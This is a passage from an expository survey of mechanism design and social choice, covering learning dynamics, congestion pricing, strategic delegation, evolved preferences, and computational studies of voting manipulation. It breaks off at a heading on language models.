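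The necessity proof and Cabrales and Serrano's mechanism both rely on people being willing to make changes that gain them nothing. If people switched only for a strict gain, the proof would give Maskin monotonicity as the necessary condition, but people in the mechanism could be stuck with nothing forever, because one person usually can't restore agreement.

### Results that depend on how people make mistakes

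A designer can implement more rules if people occasionally switch to a worse message by mistake. The population then never settles completely, but as mistakes become very rare, it may spend almost all its time in a few states, which economists call stochastically stable.

*Stochastically stable implementation* (Cabrales and Serrano, 2011) assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. With at least five people and enough variety in their preferences, a mechanism can implement any efficient rule that guarantees everyone a minimum, even if the rule is not quasimonotonic. The 2007 paper has a similar result, but assumes that people are less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more, with a small adjustment for how the outcome compares with what they asked for. Three people are enough for this result and the rule need not be efficient, but one of the goods must work like money.

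In the 2007 proof for equally likely mistakes, people have to make three mistakes to leave a true agreement but at most two to leave a false one. If each mistake has a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, compared with one in a million for two. The population therefore stays at a true agreement roughly 1,000 times as long as at a false one. But a population that starts at a false agreement may take about a million rounds to leave it. Cabrales and Serrano warn that a planner who relies on this kind of result needs a lot of patience.

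Changing the assumption about mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose people are careless when they agree on the truth, making mistakes one time in 100, but careful during a false agreement, making them one time in 100,000. The three mistakes in a row needed to end the true agreement then have a chance of one in a million, while the two needed to end the false one have a chance of one in 10 billion, so the population spends most of its time in the false agreement. The economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised this objection to such models in general in 1996. It doesn't apply to quasimonotonic rules under Cabrales and Serrano's conditions, because the population reaches the right outcome without any mistakes.

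Cabrales and Serrano also considered people who do not know one another's preferences. In their model, people forget each outcome after seeing it, because otherwise they could use past outcomes to work out one another's preferences. Honest reporting must still be an equilibrium, even when the model allows for mistakes.

### Tolls instead of reports

A planner may not need to ask people for their preferences. William Sandholm's *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002) considers a road network whose manager does not know drivers' preferences and cannot choose their routes. The manager can only charge tolls that depend on the traffic.

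Suppose 6,000 drivers choose between a motorway that always takes 60 minutes and a bridge that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. Without a toll, drivers keep moving to the bridge until all 6,000 use it and it also takes 60 minutes. The average journey is shortest, at 45 minutes, when 3,000 drivers take each route.

The right toll equals the delay that each driver causes for the others. An extra driver on the bridge adds a hundredth of a minute to everyone's crossing, so with 3,000 drivers the toll is worth 30 minutes. If everyone values time equally, the choices look like this:

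| Drivers on the bridge | Crossing time | Toll, in minutes | Total cost of the bridge | Cost of the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

When fewer than 3,000 drivers use the bridge, others gain by moving to it, and when more than 3,000 use it, drivers gain by leaving. With the toll, every switch that benefits a driver also reduces total travel time. Sandholm proved that drivers therefore reach the efficient pattern under any reasonable process in which they adjust without looking ahead.

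This result is unusually robust, but it applies only when the goal is efficiency, not to every rule a society might choose. The manager must also know how traffic causes delay. Convergence from every starting point requires total welfare to have a single peak, because otherwise people who make only small improvements could get stuck on a lower peak. Sandholm's models of roads, computer networks and pollution all meet this condition.

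The economists Ratul Lahkar and Saptarshi Mukherjee later applied the evolutionary approach to large populations in which each person's payoff depends on their own action and the total of everyone's actions, as with contributions to a public good. When people gain more from effort if others make more effort, there may be several equilibria. Bandhu and Lahkar point out in *Evolutionary robustness of dominant strategy implementation* that a population can then stay in a worse equilibrium despite the prices.

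One solution is to ask people to report their preferences, then use the reports to assign everyone an effort level and a payment. The payments make honesty strictly dominant, meaning that it leaves a person better off than any lie, whatever others report. The population then becomes honest under every process in which the use of a report grows by a higher percentage the better off it leaves people.

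### Can learning fail to eliminate a strictly worse strategy?

Bandhu and Lahkar's solution relies on a learning process that eliminates strictly dominated strategies. The replicator and best-reply dynamics do this, but many other plausible processes do not. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2011 that strictly dominated strategies can survive in some games under any dynamics that meet four broad conditions: the population responds smoothly to payoffs, tends to move towards strategies that pay better, comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, and can discover strategies that nobody is using.

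Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Add a fourth move that works exactly like scissors but always earns slightly less. If the population keeps cycling between moves, at times many people will be playing paper. One of them who tries the inferior scissors will see a clear improvement and may switch, without noticing that ordinary scissors would be better still. As the cycle repeats, the inferior move keeps gaining new users.

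The theorem does not cover the replicator dynamics, because a strategy that nobody uses never appears under them, or best-reply dynamics, because they do not respond smoothly. These two properties are convenient assumptions that people may not satisfy.

The theorem is less worrying for a mechanism in which honesty is strictly better than every other message. If people switch only to messages that would currently give them a better outcome, honest people will stay honest. The theorem matters more for designs like Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 mechanism, which relies on removing dominated messages in stages. There, a message that lies about your own preferences is strictly worse than the same message with that one lie corrected, but the corrected message need not be the best available. The theorem shows that strict dominance alone cannot guarantee that learning succeeds, though it does not prove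 that learning fails in this mechanism.

### Mechanisms built for people who learn

A designer can build a mechanism that works under many kinds of learning, rather than test an existing one under a single kind. One way is to limit how much each person's best reply changes when others change their messages. Suppose the largest error in anyone's reply is never more than half the largest error in the messages they are responding to. The largest error then at least halves in each round, and after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its original size.

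*Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) applies this idea, which Paul Healy and Laurent Mathevet developed earlier, to sharing goods among people who can only communicate with their neighbours in a network. People converge to the efficient division whether they respond to the last round, the last several rounds or the whole history. The mechanism has one Nash equilibrium, where the taxes and subsidies add up to zero. The designer must know limits on how quickly each person's benefit from an extra unit declines, an assumption that is easier to justify for something like network capacity than for political preferences.

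The 2025 mechanism by Banerjee and colleagues is designed for people who learn by regret. After each round, they calculate their regret for every other message, which is how much more they would have earned on average by always sending it. They then choose among the messages with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to that regret. If one message would have earned 30 more and another 10 more, they choose the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. They need to know how the mechanism works and what the others did, but not what the others want.

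Under this kind of learning, the pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria in the long run. These are like Nash equilibria, except that people's choices may be linked, as when drivers respond to the same traffic light. In Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism, every correlated equilibrium gives the prescribed outcome.

The test was a simulated sale between one buyer and one seller. The item costs the seller either 2 or 8 and is worth either 12 or 20 to the buyer. The rule sets a price of 6 if the cost is 2 and the value is 12, and 10 otherwise. In the simulation, the true cost was 8 and the true value was 12, so the price should have been 10.

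If the two sides falsely report a cost of 2, the price is 6 and the seller loses 2. The seller can challenge the report by selling half the item for 3, which reduces the loss to 1. A seller whose cost really was 2 would not do this, because it would cut the profit from 4 to 2.

| Mechanism | Rounds before the simulation converged |
|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues' design | About 200 |
| A 2022 design for Nash equilibrium | Typically 2,500 or more |
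| The 2022 design, changed to resemble Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 mechanism | About 5,000 |

The older designs also charged much more in fines and other transfers along the way. These figures come from a single case with two participants and four possible preference profiles, and they measure how fast simulated learners adjust, so they are weak evidence about larger groups or real people. Even 200 rounds would be practical only for decisions repeated often. An online market could run 200 rounds in a day, but an election held every four years would need 800 years.

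## Evolutionary models: what happens when voters, values and delegates change?

In the models so far, people change their messages, but the population and its preferences stay the same. In real societies, voters are born, die, move in and out, change their minds and appoint delegates. These changes can alter the result even if every ballot is honest and the rule stays the same.

### The same rule with different voters

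Suppose 60% of a society supports policy X, 40% supports policy Y, and the majority decides. Everyone votes as their parents did. Supporters of X increase by 1% a generation and supporters of Y by 5%. After *n* generations, the number of Y supporters for each X supporter is

*(0.40 × 1.05ⁿ) ÷ (0.60 × 1.01ⁿ)*

This first exceeds 1 when *n* is 11.

| Generation | Share supporting Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|
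| 0 | 40.0% | X |
| 5 | 44.7% | X |
| 10 | 49.6% | X |
| 11 | 50.5% | Y |
| 20 | 59.2% | Y |

The mathematics is close to replicator dynamics, with births in place of payoffs. If a generation lasts 25 years, the change takes 275 years. Changes of mind can alter the result faster. If both groups grew at the same rate but 4% of X supporters' children switched to Y in each generation, Y would win after five generations.

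The process is faithful throughout because it always applies the rule to whoever is voting at the time, though the founders might still feel cheated. The calculation is exact, but its assumptions are crude, since children often disagree with their parents and birth rates rarely stay constant for centuries.

In a small group, a few newcomers can change the winner. With the options in the order A, C, B, the median rule elects C for the nine voters. If two people who rank A over C over B join, six of the eleven voters name A, so A wins.

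### Who decides who counts?

People can also bring about such changes on purpose. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers AI systems designed to follow the combined values of a society. Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values so that the outcome suits the manipulator better. Strategic voting is only one example. Others involve standing (whose values count), measurement (how the process learns what those values are) or aggregation (how it combines them). A manipulator can change the design of the process or work within it:

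| | Changing the design | Working within the design |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None, because Baum treats every change to aggregation as a change of design |

Some of these methods are slow. Baum mentions Israel's fertility policy, which aimed partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of minorities in many countries. But if AI systems ever had standing, their owners could quickly create new voters by copying software. Starting from one AI voter, 33 doublings would produce about 8.6 billion, more than the human population. Checks against false-name attacks would not help, because each copy would be a genuine member of the electorate. Someone who found a way to alter one copy's values might be able to do the same to every copy.

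Baum's historical examples show that people have used most of these methods in politics. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few AI systems of this kind existed in 2024 and most of those were for research.

The more fundamental problem is circularity. Baum argues that a society's combined values cannot settle questions of standing, measurement and aggregation, because the answers determine what the combined values are. Suppose the nine voters vote on whether to admit the two newcomers. Admitting them would change the winner from C to A, so the four supporters of A vote in favour and the other five vote against. If the newcomers can vote too, the proposal passes by 6 to 5. Both electorates approve of their own membership, so requiring that approval doesn't determine which one to use.

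This part of Baum's case is a matter of logic, but it applies only to the starting point. Once a society has an electorate, that electorate can change who belongs to it, as happened when parliaments elected by men gave women the vote.

### Fixing the electorate or protecting rights

A society could decide who counts as a voter before anyone has a reason to manipulate the electorate. If a process counts only people who were alive on a certain date, later births and AI copies add no votes. But people could still gain influence by killing rivals, and all the eligible voters will eventually die.

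The society could instead freeze each group's share of the vote. In the example with policies X and Y, the Y group would make up 59% of the population after 20 generations but still have 40% of the votes. Each member of the X group would then have about 2.2 times as much voting power as each member of the Y group. Freezing the shares would also preserve the effects of past violence. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, society's combined values might give considerably more weight to nonhumans and future generations.

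Another defence is to exempt some rights from the vote. Baum suggests three tests for whether a manipulation is bad: whether the society's existing process for making collective choices opposes it, whether it makes standing, measurement or aggregation worse, and whether an independent ethical theory condemns it. If only living people have standing, killing people is not bad by the second test. Under a dictator whose laws do not come from any collective choice, it is not bad by the first either. Baum concludes that a standard for judging manipulation must come from outside the process.

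That standard has drawbacks too. Someone must choose the rights without relying on the vote, and every right takes some options away from voters. If a later majority can repeal the rights, they offer limited protection, but if nobody can, they bind people who may no longer accept them. Baum also considers an AI system that mainly maximises total wellbeing and follows society's choices only where this reduces wellbeing very little. Manipulators might then try to alter beings' capacity for happiness.

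A short list of rights, such as the rights to live, have children and vote, still looks like the best compromise. It rules out the most violent methods while leaving people free to persuade each other. Baum's definition of manipulation includes teaching ethics, which few people would want to prevent.

### Sending someone more extreme

People can also change who takes part by sending delegates. Suppose Jan and Kit must choose a number from 0 to 10. Jan's ideal is 4, Kit's is 8, and each wants the result as close as possible to their own. Each sends a delegate, and the process averages the delegates' sincere positions.

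| Jan's delegate | Kit's delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |

If both send someone who agrees with them, the result is 6. Jan can do better by sending a delegate who wants 0, which brings the result down to 4. Kit's best reply is a delegate who wants 10, which brings it back up to 5. Jan would now like an even lower delegate and Kit an even higher one, but 0 and 10 are the ends of the scale, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one.

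Whoever sets the ends of the scale therefore affects the result. If the scale ran from 0 to 20, Kit would send a delegate who wanted 16, Jan's delegate would still want 0, and the result would be 8, exactly what Kit wanted.

The problem is the averaging, which also failed in the office with the thermostat. Checking that the delegates are honest would not help, because they already are. The designer could instead add a phantom vote at 6 and take the median of the three positions. With delegates at 4 and 8, the result is 6, and neither person can improve on it by sending someone else. More generally, if a rule is strategyproof and delegates vote sincerely, people gain nothing by sending a delegate with different preferences, because doing so is equivalent to misreporting their own.

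Voters seem to do something similar in real elections. Kedar (2005), in *When Moderate Voters Prefer Extreme Parties*, argues that bargaining between parties in a parliament dilutes each vote's effect on policy, and that voters often compensate by supporting parties more extreme than themselves. Kedar tested the theory with data from four parliamentary democracies and found that political institutions affected how people voted. Bos and Judd (2026), in *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking*, describe a related theory that moderates elect officeholders from opposing parties so that together they produce moderate policies.

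### When a delegate's aims change what others do

Jan gains from an extreme delegate even if Kit never finds out. In other cases, a delegate with different aims is useful only because rivals know about those aims and respond to them.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied two firms whose owners want profit but leave decisions to managers. Each owner tells the manager to maximise

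*α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue*

If α is 1, the manager cares only about profit. If α is lower, the manager gives less weight to costs and produces more. The managers know each other's instructions.

Suppose both firms make the same product at a cost of 25 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. In their model, the results are:

| Instructions | Price | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
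|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 50 | 625 | 625 |
| Only the first manager also pursues sales (α = 0.25) | 43.75 | 703 | 352 |
| Both also pursue sales (α = 0.4) | 40 | 450 | 450 |

The first owner gains by making the manager more aggressive, because the rival responds by producing less. But the second owner has the same incentive, so both end up earning less than if they had told their managers to maximise profit. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

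The result reverses if the firms sell different products and compete by setting prices. An owner then wants a manager who charges more than would maximise profit, because the rival will respond by raising prices too. Both owners earn more, and their customers pay more. Strategic delegation can therefore help or harm the people who delegate, depending on how rivals respond. The incentive to delegate strategically disappears as the number of firms becomes very large.

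### Preferences that evolve because they pay

Parents and teachers may influence preferences much as owners influence managers, without anyone planning it. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) models people who try to maximise something slightly different from their actual payoff, perhaps because they are altruistic, spiteful or concerned about status. In the model, people with higher actual payoffs have more descendants or imitators.

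A distorted preference makes people choose slightly worse actions for themselves, and it also changes what others do. In the example with two firms, suppose the first owner gives sales a weight of only 2%, while the second manager still maximises profit. The first manager then produces a third of a unit more. If the rival did not react, this would reduce the first owner's profit by 0.11. But the rival cuts output by a sixth of a unit, so the first owner's profit rises from 625 to about 629.

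For small distortions, the direct loss is roughly proportional to the square of the distortion, while the effect of the rival's response is proportional to the distortion. Halving the distortion therefore divides the loss by about four but only halves the gain. Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every game of the kind they study, some degree of almost any distortion is beneficial. If preferences that earn higher payoffs spread through a population, it will therefore not converge to people who simply maximise their payoffs.

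"Almost every" allows exceptions, and a designer can deliberately create one. If honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone else, they have no reason to respond to your preferences, so you cannot gain by changing how they respond.

Under other rules, evolved preferences create a problem even when everyone reports honestly. If Jan's descendants imitate whoever does best, they may come to sincerely want 0. A process that averages their honest reports then faithfully carries out preferences that spread only because they helped in bargaining.

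The proof assumes that people can see each other's preferences. The published version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), also shows that distorted preferences can survive when people observe them imperfectly. Rivals cannot respond to preferences that are completely hidden. The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that, in that case, evolution favours behaviour that is a Nash equilibrium for people's actual payoffs.

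Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can destabilise a strict Nash equilibrium, where anyone who deviates alone does worse. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that all such equilibria remain stable if people receive signals that reveal almost nothing about an opponent's preferences, however often the signals arrive. How much is revealed can therefore matter more than how often, which is relevant to software delegates because publishing a delegate's instructions reveals its aims completely.

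### Delegating to AI without checking

Evolutionary models of delegation to AI give mixed results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a model of budget votes in which software delegates learned how absent voters usually voted. When these delegates took part, the results were similar to those with full turnout. In another model, people became less cooperative when the AI agents around them were cooperative enough to exploit. Han and colleagues call for experiments to test the assumptions of such models.

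Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, asks what happens when people can choose how carefully to check an AI system's work. The paper describes five strategies:

- **Reflective augmentation:** challenge the output and accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons yourself.
- **Collaborative synthesis:** develop the answer with the AI over several rounds.
- **Supervisory verification:** let the AI produce an answer, then check it before use.
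- **Selective offloading:** check carefully when the stakes are high and delegate the rest.
- **Instrumental delegation:** accept the output by default, with little or no checking.

People switch strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila suggests that people who care most about how much work they produce will settle on instrumental delegation.

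The collective problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does best by delegating while others check, second best when everyone checks, third best when everyone delegates, and worst by checking while others delegate. Everyone therefore delegates, although all would be better off if everyone checked. Hila calls this delegation lock-in. The conclusion follows directly from the order of payoffs, which Hila assumes rather than measures.

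Hila also gives a formula for the benefit of delegating:

*benefit = quality of the results ÷ effort + r × number of people delegating*

The last term represents the advantage of doing what others do. Hila expects quality to fall once adoption passes some threshold, as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, but does not estimate the threshold. In the text, quality can rise at first, but under the accompanying mathematical condition it falls from the start.

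The formula does not produce lock-in by itself, because it leaves out what happens to people who keep checking. Suppose the benefit of delegating falls from 5 to 4 as delegation spreads:

| Share who delegate | Benefit of delegating | Benefit of checking, if delegation by others does no harm | Benefit of checking, if careful people fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
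| 100% | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

If delegation by others doesn't harm people who check, the population settles with half its members delegating. If people who check fall behind when others delegate, delegating is always better and everyone ends up with a payoff of 4, although they could all have had 4.5. The prediction therefore depends on how much delegation harms those who still check, which researchers could measure.

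In Hila's account, a lasting minority of careful users could prevent lock-in, as could institutions that require people to disclose their use of AI, record their sources and submit to audits. Lock-in could also break down as undetected errors accumulate. These outcomes are plausible, but Hila does not solve the model to find when each would occur.

The argument covers AI use in general, including people who let software fill in their ballots. If many voters use the same software without checking it, one error could shift all their votes in the same direction.

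### Would faster decisions make value conflicts harder to live with?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that humanity has no consistent common objective, but has managed without one because decisions took time, their effects often stayed local, and institutions could put off conflicts for decades. They argue that artificial general intelligence would speed up decisions and connect different parts of society more closely, so conflicts would become acute before institutions could adapt.

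Sornette and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem in support of the first step, but the theorem does not prove that a particular society's preferences conflict, and it is not about speed. The rest of the argument relies on history and analogy, without a formal model.

Voting less often can protect voters when every policy change harms them. Suppose three voters are in a Condorcet cycle, so a majority always prefers some other option to the current one. If they vote once a year, they can change policy once a year, but with daily votes they could change it 365 times. Using a much faster computer would not require them to vote more often.

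Faster feedback can also help. Whether it makes a society more or less stable depends partly on how large each correction is relative to the error. Suppose a policy is 8 units too high, and each correction removes half the error. The error falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and more frequent corrections shrink it sooner. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the policy goes from 8 too high to 12 too low, then 18 too high and 27 too low, and more frequent corrections make the error grow faster.

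Sornette and colleagues accept that powerful tools can be stabilising when many people have them and the tasks are simple. They expect the opposite in politics and the economy, where a few actors usually exploit new possibilities first. Their examples include the 2010 Flash Crash, when fast trading algorithms contributed to a sudden market collapse, and a 1983 Soviet false alarm about a nuclear attack. These cases show that fast, closely connected systems can fail dangerously. But we can't tell from a list of failures how often speed causes them, because the list leaves out cases where a quick response prevented a crisis.

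They also expect a major global transition around 2050, give or take 20 years, based on long-term trends in population, technology and the economy. Even if the date proves right, that would not confirm their explanation, since such a transition could have many other causes.

They advise keeping delays and approval steps that serve a purpose, especially for decisions that are large or hard to reverse. For example, a waiting period before new voters count would give a society time to notice that someone was mass-producing AI voters, but it would also keep genuine newcomers from voting on laws that already apply to them. Delays favour whoever benefits from the current policy, so choosing their length is a political decision.

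## Computer studies of how often and how easily rules are manipulated

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that somebody can gain by lying in at least one preference profile, but such profiles could be very rare. In a tiny election we can count them. Three voters who rank three options can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaks, a voter can gain by lying only if all three first choices differ, so that A wins on the tie-break. Anyone who ranks A last can then elect their second choice by voting for it. At least one voter can do this in 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six.

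The number of possible profiles soon becomes too large to check one by one. Twenty voters ranking five options can produce more than 10⁴¹ profiles, so researchers rely on general proofs, random samples and programs that learn to search for manipulations.

### Making lies hard to find

A lie that would help a voter does no harm if nobody can find it. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) traces this idea to 1989, when John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick constructed a voting rule for which finding such a lie is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which with one winner is instant runoff. Lang (2022), in *From AI to Computational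 Social Choice*, explains the hope behind this work, which is that if a computer struggles to find a helpful lie, people will do no better and may not even look.

Computational difficulty protects a rule against a single voter only when there are many options. With five options there are only 120 possible rankings, and with ten about 3.6 million, so a computer can try them all. With 20 there are more than 10¹⁸, which is too many to try. Groups face a harder problem because they have to coordinate their ballots, and for some rules that is NP-hard even with a fixed number of options.

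NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate because of a few contrived profiles and still be easy to manipulate in all the others.

### How often a random lie works

Friedgut and colleagues therefore studied typical cases. They assume that every voter is equally likely to have any ranking, then replace one randomly chosen voter's ballot with a random one. In the election with three voters, such a lie succeeds 2 times in 81, or about 2.5% of the time. For any rule with three options and *n* voters, they proved that the chance of success is at least

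*C × ε⁶ ÷ n*

Here *C* is a tiny, fixed positive number, and ε measures how far the rule is from the theorem's exceptions. If ε is 0.1, we would have to change the winner in at least 10% of profiles to turn the rule into a dictatorship or leave it with only two possible winners. If the rule treats all options alike, ε² replaces ε⁶ and the constant is much larger.

Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended the result to four or more options, for rules that treat all options alike. In their version, a voter randomly reorders four neighbouring options on the ballot. The chance that this helps the voter is small but does not shrink exponentially as the election grows, so a program can find useful lies by guessing repeatedly.

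Many real rules don't treat options alike, including any rule with an alphabetical tie-break. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that condition. With *k* options, they proved that the share of profiles in which somebody can gain by lying is at least

*ε¹⁵ ÷ (10³⁹ × n⁶⁷ × k¹⁶⁶)*

where ε is now the distance from the nearest strategyproof rule. For nine voters, three options and an ε of 0.1, this comes to about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷. The original theorem does far better, since one bad profile among 10 million is already 1 in 10⁷. The new bound overtakes the old one only at about 400 voters, when both are absurdly small. Mossel and Rácz did not try to make it tight. What they established is that the share cannot shrink exponentially as voters are added, which rules out the hope that manipulable profiles become negligible in that sense.

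Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality, the share of profiles that a single voter can manipulate shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, so with 100 times as many voters, the upper bound on that share is ten times lower. They also give reasons why the difficulty of computing a manipulation may still offer some protection. Real preferences are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a few voters can find a profitable lie. These are fair points about large elections with many options, but they don't apply to a committee choosing among five options, where a member could compute a manipulation on a laptop.

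### Networks that learn to lie

A voter who can try every ballot still needs to know how the others will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, tested how much a manipulator can do without full knowledge. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes, each to cast one ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Everyone else voted honestly. Each network received its voter's own valuations and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

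- each option's number of first-place votes;
- the order of those totals;
- the winner of each head-to-head contest;
- the margins in those contests;
- the order of the margins;
- the winner if everyone voted honestly.

They compared each network's average gain with that of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always picks the best reply.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
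| Borda | Most points | Highly manipulable |
| Plurality | Most first places | Highly manipulable, even from the order of the totals |
| Black's | The Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Borda | Shares Borda's weakness |
| Nanson | Repeatedly drops options with below-average Borda scores | Manipulable under two of three models of preferences |
| Stable Voting | A version of Split Cycle with fewer ties | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |
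| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | Resistant, although an ideal manipulator does well |
| Minimax | The option whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest | Among the two most resistant overall |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the narrowest win in each majority cycle, then picks the unbeaten options | Among the two most resistant overall |

Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of options can grow, but the networks still manipulated it when there were at most six options.

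The networks' success also depended on the kind of information they received. Networks given only the winner under honest voting achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information gained almost nothing or did worse than honest voters. With six options, first-place totals were of little use except under plurality.

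In the example with nine voters, C wins under Minimax if everyone is honest. If one supporter of B lies by ranking A above C, A beats C by 5 to 4, while B still beats A and C still beats B. All three options then tie, and Holliday and colleagues break ties by lottery. The voter has exchanged a certain second choice for an equal chance of each option, which helps only if they value C at less than halfway between A and B. To plan this, the voter has to know that changing one vote would reverse the result between A and C.

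### What invented preferences can show

Holliday and colleagues generated preferences in three ways. In the first, voters' valuations were independent and random. In the second, voters' rankings varied around a common ranking. In the third, voters and options were points on a plane, and voters preferred nearby options. Lying helped voters most with random valuations and least on the plane, where even the best networks could not learn to benefit from lying under Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

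The three-voter election is just as sensitive to assumptions about voters' preferences. Suppose the plurality rule and the tie-break stay the same, but the options lie on a line and all single-peaked rankings are equally likely. If A is in the middle, no voter can ever gain by lying. If B or C is in the middle, some voter can gain in 12 of the 64 profiles, slightly more than the original one in six.

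Simulations are therefore good for comparing rules under shared assumptions, and a ranking of rules that holds under several models deserves some trust. But they can't be used to estimate how often members of a particular society have a reason to lie. Friedgut and colleagues point out that, for any rule, we could choose a distribution consisting only of profiles in which nobody gains by lying. Holliday and colleagues also left open what happens when everyone acts strategically.

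### Voters who revise their ballots in turn

Online polls often let people see the current result and change their votes. In models of iterative voting, voters take turns changing their ballots whenever this would produce a winner they prefer. Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* that plurality with a fixed tie-break always settles, whatever order voters move in, provided that they switch only to an option that then wins. If ties are broken at random, voting can cycle indefinitely, although some sequence of improvements always leads to an equilibrium.

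*Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) credits earlier researchers with showing that, among rules that award points by rank, the only other one guaranteed to converge is veto, where each person votes against one option. Under the Borda count, two voters are enough to produce a cycle, for example when voter 1 prefers A to B to C, voter 2 prefers B to C to A, and ties break alphabetically.

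| Step | Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Points for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | B, C, A | 2, 3, 1 | B |
| 1 | A, C, B | B, C, A | 2, 2, 2 | A |
| 2 | A, C, B | C, B, A | 2, 1, 3 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 2, 2, 2 | A |
| 4 | A, B, C | B, C, A | 2, 3, 1 | B |

Each change of vote helps the person who makes it, but after four changes the votes are back where they started. A program that waits for the voting to settle would never finish, so someone has to set a deadline, and the winner depends on when it falls.

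Plurality voting can also cycle if people change their votes at the same time. Suppose three voters rank A first, three rank B, C, A and three rank C, B, A. All three candidates tie, and A wins on the tie-break. Any one of the last six voters could defeat A by switching to their second choice, but if all six do so at once, the totals don't change and A wins again. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) gives examples for approval voting.

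Uncertainty can help voting settle. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that voting settles even when groups change their votes together, if voters avoid any vote when another would do at least as well in every situation they think possible and better in some. The proof does not establish how long this takes.

Whether revision improves the outcome depends on what we compare it with. With the nine voters under plurality, the process ends when the ninth switches to B. A majority prefers B to A, but C, the Condorcet winner, never gets a second vote. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* explains why this is typical. No single switch can elect an option that starts two or more votes behind the leader, so no one switches to it. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2021) found in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* that revision under plurality raises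 welfare on average, although the worst cases are poor.

### Rules designed by machine learning

Researchers also train neural networks to be the rule. An and Du (2026), in *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review this work, much of which concerns auctions. The usual test of strategyproofness is regret:

*regret = the most a person could gain by misreporting, compared with reporting honestly*

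A strategyproof mechanism has zero regret for every person in every profile. Nobody can check every profile of continuous valuations, so designers train the network to keep average regret low on a sample. This is much weaker than a proof. If regret is 0 in 999 sampled profiles and 50 in the other, the average is only 0.05, but a person in that one profile could gain 50 by lying. The search for the best lie may also miss it, and real bidders may differ from the sample. An and Du warn that such constraints can fail without anyone noticing, and list certification among the field's open problems. Designers can avoid some of these problems by restricting the network's structure so that it satisfies a condition automatically.

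*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (Li, Shah and Giusti, 2026) does this for equal treatment of voters and of options. Its networks can also be trained to imitate existing rules. After training on elections with up to 50 voters and 10 options, they were tested on elections with 100 voters and 20 options. They picked the right winner every time for Borda, 92% of the time for plurality and 49% of the time for the single transferable vote. A few lines of code can compute these rules exactly, so the networks should not be used to count ballots under them.

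Researchers can also use neural networks to find new voting rules. Li and colleagues trained one network to choose winners that maximise welfare, while a second learned to vote strategically on behalf of about 20% of the electorate. When the strategic voters knew only their own valuations, or knew everyone's, they reduced welfare less than they did under a rule trained only on honest ballots. When they knew who would have won under honest voting, they could still exploit the rule to some extent. This training protects against the kinds of strategic voter that the second network can imitate, but a cleverer voter may find a new way to manipulate the rule.

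### Do language models find manipulations?

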